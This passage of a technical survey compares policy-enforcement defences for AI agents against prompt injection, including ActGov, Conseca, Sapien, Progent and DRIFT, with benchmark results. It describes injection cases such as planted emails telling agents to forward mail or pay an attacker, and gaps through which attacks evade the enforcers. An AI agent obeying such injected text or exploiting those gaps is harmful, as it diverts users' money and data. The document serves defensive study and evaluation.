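Here r is a combination of record values, v is the decision to allow or deny, and P holds if the policy gives decision v for r. The formula describes a case in which the policy's decision violates the requirement. Suppose a draft permits emails to any address found in an earlier tool result, while the requirement forbids sending data to an address from injected text. Z3 would return a case where both conditions apply, and the model would have to narrow the rule. ActGov deploys the policy only when Z3 finds no such case for any requirement.

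The proof covers the rules but not the records they rely on. A language model doesn't make the final decision in ActGov, but it fills in some of these records while the agent works, including where an argument came from. If it mistakes an attacker's address for one the user supplied, the verified rules may allow the email. Zhang and colleagues limit the model to choosing from predefined values, which reduces the errors it can make but doesn't eliminate them.

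The main ActGov experiments used GPT-5.5 to draft the policies over ten rounds, with human review. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with any of four agent models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov lowered utility without attacks from 87.8% to 75.5%. With Progent, utility was 81.6%, but 0.8% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, a test set whose tasks require agents to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties, the agent completed 76.7% of tasks undefended, 60.0% with ActGov and 21.7% with Progent. ActGov reduced the attack success rate there from 8.6% to 0.7%.

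Those policies came from examples in the same test set. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, utility dropped from 60.0% to 10.0%. When they applied the AgentDyn policy to AgentDojo, it dropped from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded, but the agents completed few tasks. The published rules help explain the drop. Only eight of the 19 rules are active in both policies, and some are very specific, such as a ban on reading the bank balance after a payment unless the task calls for it.

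A model can also translate rules that people have already written in English. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's rules five times and tested each version five times on each of three tasks. Two versions matched the hand-written policy's perfect score, and the average was 89.3%. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. The original rules require a valid reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty translations required one, or a fresh confirmation, when the airline did not.

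The translations had all passed a check against a judge's verdicts on recorded runs, but the judge was the same language model that had written them, so it could have repeated its own misreadings. The recordings contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge marked all three as improper, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would also have passed. A team testing a drafted policy therefore needs examples of calls the policy should allow as well as calls it should block.

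### Rule editors and a commercial product

Security teams that don't know Datalog or Cedar can create rules by filling in web forms in *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which also has a written rule language. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination address and the session's history, and it can allow a call, deny it or send it to a person. The web interface also shows which rules matched each call, so a team can refine them based on real use. Luo and colleagues estimate that connecting an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. They report no measurements of security or of how easily people write correct rules with the forms.

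Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar arrangement in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can set these rules without changing the agent's code. Once a team attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks all tool calls by default, though AWS notes that this protection covers only traffic that passes through the gateway.

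An example policy in AWS's toolkit guide lets a "refund-agent" process only refunds below $500. Teams can first run policies in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, which would show which refunds a policy would block before customers are affected. The $500 condition limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, a newer language for limits of that kind, including rate limits, required earlier steps and cumulative effects.

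AgentCore can also draft policies from plain English. AWS describes a process that interprets the request, generates candidate policies and validates them. The candidates come with analysis findings to help people choose among them, according to AWS's *PolicyDefinition*. The model finishes drafting before the agent starts, and a person can read the Cedar text before it takes effect. These vendor descriptions don't establish how often the drafts match what a team intended.

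### Agents without a fixed purpose

Fixed rules are hardest to write for general-purpose assistants. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE needs a complete policy before the agent starts and cannot adapt it to an unforeseen task. ActGov's loss of utility outside its own test set suggests how serious this limitation can be. Even where the rules fit, someone has to update them as tools change.

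Supporters can answer that many deployed agents do have a fixed purpose, such as customer service. Another example is MALADE, a research system whose agents assess links between drugs and health outcomes. Its policy allows only one kind of agent to query the US drug regulator's database, and only after it has obtained approval in the current session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced the policy, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

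For broader agents, a rule can depend on what has happened in the session instead of on the task, so its author doesn't need to predict what users will ask for. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The assistant may edit any file for any purpose, but FORGE blocks it from publishing code until security scanners have checked every recent edit. In one run, the assistant wrote a search feature with a serious database vulnerability and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt. The assistant then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and published the code after repairing it.

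Fixed rules can also refer to the user's request, as the provenance policy does. If the operator classifies payments as a separate kind of effect, that policy would block send_money during "summarize my inbox" because the user didn't ask for a payment. It would allow a payment for the refund request, but only after checking that Dana is the right recipient. The published selection rule picks the record with the highest or lowest value in some field, such as the largest file. It doesn't cover "the person who sent me money last week", so a developer would have to foresee that kind of description and write another rule.

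A gap of this kind let attacks through in AgentDojo. A user had asked for the best-rated hotel below a certain price, but the provenance policy had no rule for checking price or rating. In three runs without the repeated user request, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris for the attacker. FORGE allowed it because the hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking.

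## The case for a model that writes a policy for each task in advance

A developer could add the missing hotel rule to FORGE's policy, but the next user may ask for a hotel near the station, or for the one a colleague recommended. Supporters of per-task policies conclude that a general-purpose assistant needs a new policy for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) would ideally have security experts write each policy, but since that is impractical, it proposes a language model as the closest substitute.

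Tiffany and colleagues argue that one language model can restrain another because the policy generator works under much safer conditions than the agent. Both can misread a request or follow an injected instruction, but the generator reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who writes emails or web pages cannot reach it. It also translates a single request into rules, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps and drift from its goal.

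Developers can keep untrusted data away from the generator by design, but researchers have to measure whether models translate requests accurately. Accuracy is important because, as *Agenra* (2026), a paper on another authorization language for agents, points out, an enforcer cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

### Conseca: a reason for every rule

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's framework, Conseca, the policy generator receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and the trusted context, which is any other information the developer considers safe from attackers. In their prototype, the trusted context includes the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders, but not the text of emails or the contents of files.

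More context lets the generator write a tighter policy but gives attackers more places to hide instructions. If the generator knows the team's address, it can restrict messages to that address instead of allowing everyone at the company. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers decide which context to trust. Developers might trust only addresses from a domain they monitor.

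For each tool, the generator decides whether the agent may call it at all, sets conditions on the arguments and writes a reason in plain English. One of the published examples is for a user named Alice, who asks the agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". In simplified notation, the policy includes:

```
send_email    allow when sender contains "alice"
              and recipient contains "@work.com"
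              and subject contains "urgent"
delete_email  never
```

Alice didn't mention deletion, but the model ruled it out because her task doesn't need it.

The written reasons help people find errors, and this policy contains mistakes. According to the reason for the first rule, the recipient must be on the list of work users. But the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", even an outside one such as eve@work.com.attacker.net. The pattern is also case-sensitive, so it would wrongly block a reply with the subject "URGENT: server down".

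Conseca relies on experts, or possibly automated checkers, to confirm that each condition matches its reason. Developers can also ask the user to approve a policy before the agent starts, but doing this for every request would leave users with much of the work that Conseca is supposed to save them. In their conference talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian still considered it an open question whether people can trust generated policies.

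Ordinary code enforces the policy. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else. The agent gives up after ten failures in a row.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with a Linux agent that used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 20 tasks included backing up important files by email and removing duplicate files. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Conseca sometimes blocked a step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and this simple agent couldn't find another way to complete the task.

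Tsai and Bagdasarian tested security by planting one email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to categorize mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". With Conseca, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did under the permissive fixed policy, which let the attack through. The test used one attack and 20 invented tasks, so it shows only that the idea can work, and they call the results preliminary.

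Google Cloud has since adopted the design for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a service that uses both the user's request and rules people have written in plain language. The service denies any tool call that breaks those rules or departs from what the user intended.

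Conseca checks each call separately, so it cannot limit how many emails an agent sends or make a payment depend on a transaction the agent has just read. Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed rules about whole sequences of calls as future work, and both also co-wrote Sapien, which has such rules.

### Sequences, choices and interleaving

A Sapien policy describes the order in which an agent may call its tools. It uses the notation of regular expressions, which programmers normally use to search for patterns in text:

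- `a . b` permits a and then b.
- `a + b` permits either a or b.
- `a*` permits any number of calls to a, including none, while `a+` requires at least one.
- `a || b` permits both parts, with their steps interleaved in any order.

The enforcer allows a call only if it continues a permitted sequence. Under `read_inbox . send_email`, for instance, it blocks an email until the agent has read the inbox, and then allows exactly one.

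Interleaving suits requests that contain several independent jobs. If two jobs have two steps each, there are six ways to order the four steps while keeping each job's steps in sequence. With five steps each, there are 252. The generator can cover all these orderings with one symbol instead of listing them.

Sometimes the enforcer cannot tell which job a call belongs to. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with a search of the mailbox, and the policy leaves the search terms open because the agent may word them in different ways. The enforcer handles this by keeping several interpretations at once:

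1. The agent searches for "Bob". This could be the first step of either job, so the enforcer records both possibilities.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". In one interpretation this search belongs to the invoice job, and in the other it belongs to the reply to Bob.
3. The agent forwards message 9. The policy requires this to be an Acme invoice from the search made for the invoice job. That is true in only one interpretation, so the enforcer discards the other.
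4. The agent replies to message 7, and the enforcer checks the reply against the results of the search for "Bob".

### From "Pay my Acme invoice" to a blocked payment

Rules about order still leave the arguments open. Sapien therefore lets a policy store a call's arguments and result under a name and refer to them later. The generator can also write short Python functions, called predicates, that test an argument against the stored data. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy of the kind Tiffany and colleagues describe might look like this, with invented tool names:

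```
list_invoices@inv .
pay_invoice(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(is_due))

def is_due(amount):
    return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

The generator can write a test for the amount the user owes without having that amount, because the documentation shows that list_invoices returns vendors and amounts. "@inv" stores the list, and is_due checks it for an Acme invoice with the proposed amount.

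Suppose the list contains a $240 invoice from Acme and a $900 invoice from another company, Globex, with an injected instruction in the Globex entry. The agent might then proceed as follows:

1. It guesses the amount and tries to pay Acme $200 immediately. The enforcer blocks the payment because the agent has not read the list.
2. It calls list_invoices, and the enforcer stores the result.
3. It follows the injected instruction and tries to pay Globex $900. The enforcer blocks this because the policy fixes the vendor as Acme.
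4. It tries to pay Acme $900. The function finds no Acme invoice for that amount, so the enforcer blocks this call too.
5. It pays Acme $240, and the payment goes through. The policy permits only one payment, so a second attempt would fail.

When the enforcer blocks a call, the agent receives a message explaining why. If a predicate rejected an argument, the message includes the predicate's source code. The agent can also see the whole policy from the start, which helps it plan calls that the enforcer will accept.

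An attacker may have written the data that the check uses, but cannot change the check itself. Tiffany and colleagues therefore allow untrusted data in enforcement but not in policy generation. The protection still depends on what the check compares. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", Tiffany and colleagues describe a policy that permits a payment only to a sender, and only for an amount, from the past week's transactions. In the invented bank account, Dana sent $40 and the attacker sent $1. If the amount must be one that the user received, the policy permits paying either amount to either person, though only $40 to Dana is correct. In the published language, each predicate receives only its own argument, so no predicate can require the recipient and the amount to come from the same transaction.

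That is still a large improvement on the 1,999 wrong payments under an allowlist, because the agent can make only one payment and the attacker can gain at most $40. A generator that took "last week" to mean the previous calendar week would exclude the $1 that arrived this morning, leaving only the correct refund. But if the user meant the last seven days and Dana had also paid this morning, the same reading would block the refund.

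### Tasks that appear only in the data

Some requests don't describe the task at all. If a user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the generator can foresee that the agent will open the list, but has no idea what comes afterwards. It would have to permit every tool to be sure that the task could succeed. Sapien instead lets it leave a gap in the policy:

```
get_page(url=TODO_LIST)@todo . defer(gen_todo)
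```

After the agent opens the page, it asks Sapien for a further policy to cover the tasks listed there. The function gen_todo puts the page's text into a new instruction, "Do these tasks: ...", and the generator writes a policy for that instruction. In one example, the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of some notes. The new policy permits only two calls that change anything, one for each task, and fixes the recipient of each.

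This gives the generator text from outside the request, which Sapien otherwise prevents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent because the user chose to take the tasks from that page. However, anyone who can edit the page can also influence the policy. Progent may let a model revise its rules after any tool result, whereas Sapien does so only for a source the user has designated.

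Deferral can allow a task that an allowlist would block. In one AgentDojo test, a user asked the agent to carry out a TODO list from an email. The allowlist's generator withheld send_email because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything and an attacker could use the tool to leak data. The TODO list included sending a reply, so the task failed. Sapien waited until the agent had read the email, then allowed send_email only to the email's sender.

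Code also cannot check whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. For such cases, a predicate can call a language model with a yes/no question and only the two texts to compare. An instruction hidden in the document might cause the model to answer yes wrongly. The attacker could then influence the email's contents, but the other rules would still limit the agent to one message to the recipient the user named. Sapien's generator has instructions to use these questions only where ordinary code won't work.

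### What a hijacked agent could still do

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, using each as both the agent and the policy generator. No person wrote or reviewed the policies. The generator drafted a policy with an explanation, then corrected it in a second pass against a checklist. The checklist covered, for example, whether the syntax was valid and whether the policy permitted the necessary read-only tools.

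They used the stricter security measure, under which the attacker already controls the agent. They also assumed that every yes/no check would give the attacker's preferred answer, and that any deferred policy based on data the attacker could have changed would permit everything. They relied on the model to behave properly only when it wrote the initial policy and deferred policies based on data the attacker could not have changed.

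The table shows the share of attacks that the policies ruled out, compared with an allowlist that the same model wrote for each task. There were 949 attacks on AgentDojo and, because of the cost, only 40 on a random subset of 20 Toolathlon tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
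| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

On the full Toolathlon suite, tested only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because the attacker often needs a tool unrelated to the user's task. On Toolathlon, the attacks use the task's own tools, so blocking tools by name is much less effective. The comparison slightly favours Sapien, because the allowlist's generator made only one pass, with no correction step.

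These percentages aren't comparable with the attack success rates for FORGE or Progent, because Sapien's remaining 5% to 7% on AgentDojo includes attacks that an agent might resist in practice.

Of the attacks that remain possible, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of some text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to plan a walking route across a campus and save it in a file, and the attacker wants the route to lead a student through dangerous construction zones. A policy can restrict the agent to that one file, but ordinary code cannot easily tell a safe route from a dangerous one. A yes/no check might catch the attack, but Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker can defeat it. They also include attacks through deferred instructions in this category. On AgentDojo, the attacker goal that needs no tool call makes up 36% of all remaining attacks.

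Other attacks succeed because the generator wrote a looser rule than it could have. These cases make up 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, the policy often named the right folder or code repository but not the exact file, so a hijacked agent could alter other files there. In one AgentDojo case, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but let it change the recipient. In another, the generator got a parameter's name wrong, so the real parameter had no restriction. A simple check against the tool's documentation would catch this mistake.

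The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo come from read-only tools, which the generator often leaves unrestricted because it can't predict what the agent will need to look up. One AgentDojo attack only requires the agent to visit a particular web page, which such a policy permits. The generator could restrict web access to pages it can name in advance, but this could break tasks that require browsing.

A policy also cannot make a hijacked agent do its job. If an injection persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call for Sapien to block. Sapien also does not prevent an agent from leaking information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

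### Policies that are too tight

Supporters of per-task policies can point out that Sapien prevented little work. Depending on the model, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. With the allowlist, they completed at most two fewer. FORGE's provenance policy prevented agents from completing far more of their AgentDojo tasks, although that test used GPT-4o, a much older model.

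On the full Toolathlon suite, Sapien came within 4% of the success rate without a policy. On the 20-task subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. No agent, with or without a policy, had the tool that runs arbitrary Python, because it could have bypassed most restrictions. Its absence hindered a few tasks, and the comparison doesn't show how Sapien would affect the success rate of an agent that needs to run code.

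The generator causes most of the failures by making wrong assumptions about data it cannot see. One request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", and the predicate required that exact name. The database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the correct booking failed the test. Another user asked to change a "standing order" for rent, which the simulated bank had stored as a one-time payment. The model answering the yes/no question interpreted the request literally and rejected the change. The generator also sometimes left out a read-only tool that the agent needed.

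The generator makes these mistakes because it is isolated from untrusted data, which also protects it from attack. If it could have looked at the hotel database, it would have used the right name, but it would also have read anything an attacker had put there. Better models may make fewer wrong guesses, and developers can supply more trusted context, but neither removes this trade-off.

A wrong block matters less when the agent has an alternative. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent resolved 84% of these cases within one retry. On AgentDojo, it blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but an allowed call followed only 17 of them. Most of the AgentDojo blocks affected the action the user had requested, such as sending an email or updating a payment. The agent couldn't replace that action, so it repeated the blocked call or gave up.

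Allowlists can also be too strict. An allowlist's generator cannot limit a tool's arguments, so it tends to leave out sensitive tools that the request doesn't mention. Sapien's generator can allow the same tool for only one file or recipient, which helps explain why agents completed more Toolathlon tasks with Sapien than with an allowlist.

### The time it takes

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write a policy for a Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for an allowlist. Whole tasks took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without a policy. The agent made up some of the time spent writing the policy, because the policy showed it which steps to take. On tasks where the agent succeeded both with and without Sapien, it needed about 20% fewer turns with Sapien.

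Short tasks leave little room to recover that time. On AgentDojo, Sapien took 43 to 100 seconds to write each policy, depending on the model, which was about two thirds of the total time. Filling a deferred gap took another 74 to 196 seconds on the tasks that had one. A user who wants to pay a single invoice may not want to wait over a minute for the agent to start. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar requests, or letting the agent start as soon as the first part of the policy is ready. Each check in ordinary code takes less than a millisecond, so the checks add little delay.

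### Vague requests

A per-task policy can be only as specific as the request behind it. If a user writes "handle my inbox", almost any email action could be part of the task, so Sapien permits a wide range of calls. Even a clear request can have two meanings. If a user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people named Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email under the name Bob.

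Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes the policy. This would work for "handle my inbox", because the wording itself is vague. But the problem with "reply to Bob" appears only when something reads the mailbox, and an attacker may have written some of the mailbox's contents.

*ClawGuard* (2026) also derives rules from the request, but its default is more cautious. Its generator is instructed to leave out any permission the task doesn't require. If it is unclear whether the task needs a kind of action, such as deleting files, the generator puts that action on a list that requires the user's approval. The vaguer the request, the more approval questions the user has to answer during the task.

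Sapien returns blocked calls to the agent instead of the user, because Tiffany and colleagues don't want to shift the work of enforcement onto people. They accept that some permitted actions should still require confirmation. Even when a user explicitly asks for a large transfer, it may be unclear how much risk they are willing to accept or whether they typed the wrong account number. Tiffany and colleagues would leave these cases to a separate confirmation policy that applies after Sapien allows the call. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to combine generated policies with expert-written rules or user confirmation for high-risk actions, such as unlocking a door.

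## The case for a model that revises the policy while the agent works

A Sapien policy can refer to data that nobody has read yet, but its generator still has to predict what kind of data the task will need. Supporters of revising policies during the task think this is often impossible. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and fix it. The initial policy might let the agent read the source code and run tests. The agent then finds that the crash occurs only in production and that the evidence is in a log file the policy doesn't cover. The agent cannot determine which other files it will have to read, change or run until it has read the log.

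A policy written at the start could cover such a task only by permitting almost everything. Alternatively, a language model can revise the policy as the agent learns more. The revisions then depend on what the tools return, some of which an attacker may have written. Supporters respond that ordinary code can compare each new policy with the old one. A change that allows no new call takes effect immediately, and any other change needs approval. Progent, whose rules for single calls appeared earlier, relies on this comparison.

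### Tightening and loosening

Shi and colleagues have published an example of each kind of change. In the first, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, but the agent doesn't know Apple's account number, so the initial policy has to permit payments to any recipient. Once the get_recipient tool returns the number, a revised policy permits payments only to that account.

In the second, an agent collects employees' hobbies from Slack and posts them on the company website. One employee has shared a link to a blog, and the agent decides to open it. The initial policy doesn't cover this step, so the agent can continue only if a revision adds the permission.

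Shi and colleagues treat get_recipient as a trusted source because it returns only an account number in a fixed format, whereas a Slack message can contain anything. Developers can write some policy updates as fixed rules, such as adding every account that get_recipient returns to the permitted recipients. A language model handles the updates that developers did not foresee.

### What the updater sees

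Progent keeps two sets of rules. People write the generic rules, which apply to every task and which the model cannot revise. A model writes the task-specific rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and may revise them after a tool call in two steps:

1. The model decides whether the call could make an update necessary. It sees the tool descriptions, the user's request and the call, but not the result, and it answers yes or no. Sending an email, for instance, normally reveals nothing new, so the answer should be no.
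2. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same information plus the tool's result and the current rules. It then writes a new version, with instructions to tighten the rules for security or widen them for actions the task needs.

The first step excludes the tool result, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot affect the model's decision about whether that email calls for a policy update. But the second step includes the whole email, and the model must separate useful information from injected instructions, as the agent must. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving a model unrestricted tool results at this step. They would have a model evaluate a policy change using only structured information, such as a record of the agent's steps and the proposed change. Progent instead relies on comparing the two policies after the model has finished.

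### A to-do list in four policies

An invented example shows how the parts work together. A user asks an agent to "do the task in todo.txt".

1. The first policy permits the agent to read todo.txt and nothing else. The file contains one task, which is to announce the release date in the right team channel on Slack. It adds that the date and the channel's name are in release.txt.
2. The model proposes a second policy that also permits the agent to read release.txt and to read and post in any channel whose name begins with "team-". This allows new calls, so Progent asks the user, who approves.
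3. The agent reads release.txt, which names the channel team-launch. The model proposes a third policy that permits posts only there. This allows no new call, so it takes effect without a question.
4. Before posting, the agent reads the latest messages in team-launch. One contains an injected instruction to announce the date in partner-news as well, and the model adds that channel to the policy. The fourth policy would allow a new call, so Progent asks the user again. The user refuses, and the third policy stays in force.

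In the last step, the attacker deceives the model that writes the policy but gains nothing, because that model doesn't decide whether its change to the policy needs approval.

### The test for narrowing

A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new policy allows. Any other change is an expansion. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the condition for a narrowing is

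A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

A revision that removes ten permissions and adds one is therefore an expansion. Replacing the team-launch channel with partner-news is also an expansion, even though the number of permitted channels stays the same.

Code cannot try every possible call, because there is no end to the channel names and messages an agent could write. Progent gives the question to an SMT solver, the kind of program that Z3 is. For each tool, the solver looks for argument values v that satisfy

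Allow_new(v) ∧ ¬Allow_old(v)

Here Allow(v) means the policy lets the call through. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, a specific call that only the new policy allows. If it proves no such values exist for any tool, the change is a narrowing.

In the third step of the example, the old rule permitted posts when the channel matched "team-.*", a pattern for any name that begins with "team-". The new rule requires the channel to be team-launch. The solver therefore has to satisfy

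channel = "team-launch" ∧ ¬(channel matches "team-.*")

This is impossible, since team-launch matches the pattern, so the change is a narrowing. For a change in the opposite direction, from team-launch back to all team channels, the formula is

channel matches "team-.*" ∧ ¬(channel = "team-launch")

The solver can satisfy this with, for example, channel = "team-payroll". One counterexample is enough to show that the change is an expansion. The counterexample would also help the person approving the change, because a specific channel is easier to judge than a pattern.

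This comparison is feasible only because Progent's conditions are limited. Sapien's predicates can be any Python functions, and no procedure can compare every pair of them.

The test covers only the permissions that the agent gains. Progent will apply a narrowing without asking, even if it removes a permission that the task still needs. *Agenra* checks for this kind of loss when developers revise an application's permissions, including limits that earlier calls have partly used up. In an experiment with 51 revisions, its checks certified all 21 that kept the existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that services return the same results under both policies.

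### What monotonic confinement proves

Shi and colleagues call Progent's guarantee monotonic confinement. If nobody approves an expansion, each policy allows only calls that the previous one allowed:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

No later policy can then allow a call that the initial policy P₀ did not, unless a person approves an expansion. The expanded policy becomes the new upper limit for those that follow. The argument does not depend on how the updater behaves, so it holds even if an attacker dictates every revision.

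*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) sorts defences by where their guarantees come from, and it grades Progent's permissions and its confinement differently. The permissions are rules that somebody designed, and they may be wrong, while the confinement is a proven property of how those rules can change. A proof that permissions only shrink does not show that the initial permissions were suitable.

In the example of the payment to Apple, the policy permits payments to anyone before the agent looks up the account number. Suppose an attacker gets the updater to write a rule that permits payments only to the attacker's account. The solver will correctly classify this as a narrowing, and Progent will apply it automatically. The rule permits no call that the initial policy didn't already permit, including the theft. The initial policy is broadest when the request leaves out an important detail, which is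 also when revision is most useful.

Some harmful results require only tool calls that are necessary for the task. Shi and colleagues removed two of AgentDojo's travel attacks from their tests because these steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's description could also mislead a human reader.

The other gap is a mistaken approval. If the user in the to-do-list example had accepted partner-news, the guarantee would have covered a policy that included the attacker's channel. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that users seldom refuse, but it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

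Developers can build Progent into an agent, or users can run it as a proxy between an existing agent and its tool servers. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it cannot control tools built into the agent, so the guarantee does not cover calls to those tools.

### Progent's results

Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With Progent, the rates were 1.0% and 3.9%. On both test sets, utility stayed close to the undefended agent's. Most of these runs used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. That version is about two years older than the newest models in Sapien's tests.

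In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a user who accepts whatever the agent asks for. This makes the test harder for Progent, but it also means the solver's classification had no influence on which policies took effect. The 1.0% and 3.9% therefore measure how well a model writes and revises policies, not monotonic confinement.

Shi and colleagues also compared four approval settings on AgentDojo:

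| Setting | Initial policy | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Accepted automatically | None | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic refusal | Accepted automatically | Applied | Refused | Below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Accepted automatically | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Reviewed by a person | Applied | Reviewed by a person | 0% |

The initial policy accounted for most of the improvement. It reduced the attack success rate by 37.4 percentage points, and updates with automatic approval reduced it by another 1.5. Updates also raised utility. Security improved even though Progent accepted every expansion, because only 6% of the updates were expansions and the rest tightened the policy, as in the payment to Apple.

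Automatic refusal comes closest to testing the guarantee, because the initial policy limits the agent throughout the run. It was the most secure of the three automatic settings, but some attacks can still succeed because the initial policy may already allow the attacker's call.

The result for manual approval depends on the reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed one with strong security awareness, who never grants send_money without restricting the recipient and rejects any malicious address. The reviewer also corrected the initial policy, so the 0% doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing expansions. It shows that Progent's rules can block these attacks if a person recognises them.

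The 6% suggests that users would face few questions, but according to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. A debugging agent that keeps discovering new files would probably ask for expansions much more often.

The model that writes the policy reads the name and description of every tool, including the one the attacker added. In most of the remaining failures on ASB, the attacker's tool closely resembled a legitimate one and seemed relevant to the task, so the model permitted it. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which ones to trust, but rules written by people who did know stopped every attack.

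With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model Shi and colleagues tried for writing the policies. They also tested other agents while GPT-4o wrote the policies. The rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks without help, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The rate was similar, around 1%, when they connected Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands, three existing products for building or running agents.

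### DRIFT: a model judges each deviation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, also let the policy change during a task, but a language model decides which changes are acceptable. DRIFT has three parts:

- **The planner** sees only the user's request. It writes a short sequence of tool calls and a checklist for the arguments of each call. For "book a flight from Paris to London", the checklist would block a booking from London to New York, although both use the same tool.
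- **The validator** compares each call with the plan. If a call deviates, it looks at what the tool does. Tools that only read data may run. For tools that change data or contact other people, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, the call runs and becomes part of the plan. Otherwise DRIFT asks the user.
- **The isolator** is a model that searches each tool result for instructions that conflict with the request. Ordinary code removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

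The automatic approval of reading tools is a weak point, because it ignores the leaks through web addresses that CapLite guards against.

Li and colleagues measured what each part of DRIFT contributes on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Nobody answered DRIFT's questions during the tests, so each question counted as a refusal.

| Parts in use | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
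|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but also prevented much legitimate work. When DRIFT's validator could change the plan, agents recovered most of the lost utility, but more than twice as many attacks succeeded. The validator only adds calls to the plan, so each change it accepts expands what the agent may do. Progent's updates improved security, probably because most of them narrowed the policy.

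The isolator brought the attack success rate back down. It has to recognise malicious text, which dedicated detectors did poorly in Progent's tests. Used alone, it left the rate at 9.0%. When Li and colleagues tried attacks written to get past the isolator, the rate rose only from 1.4% to about 2%.

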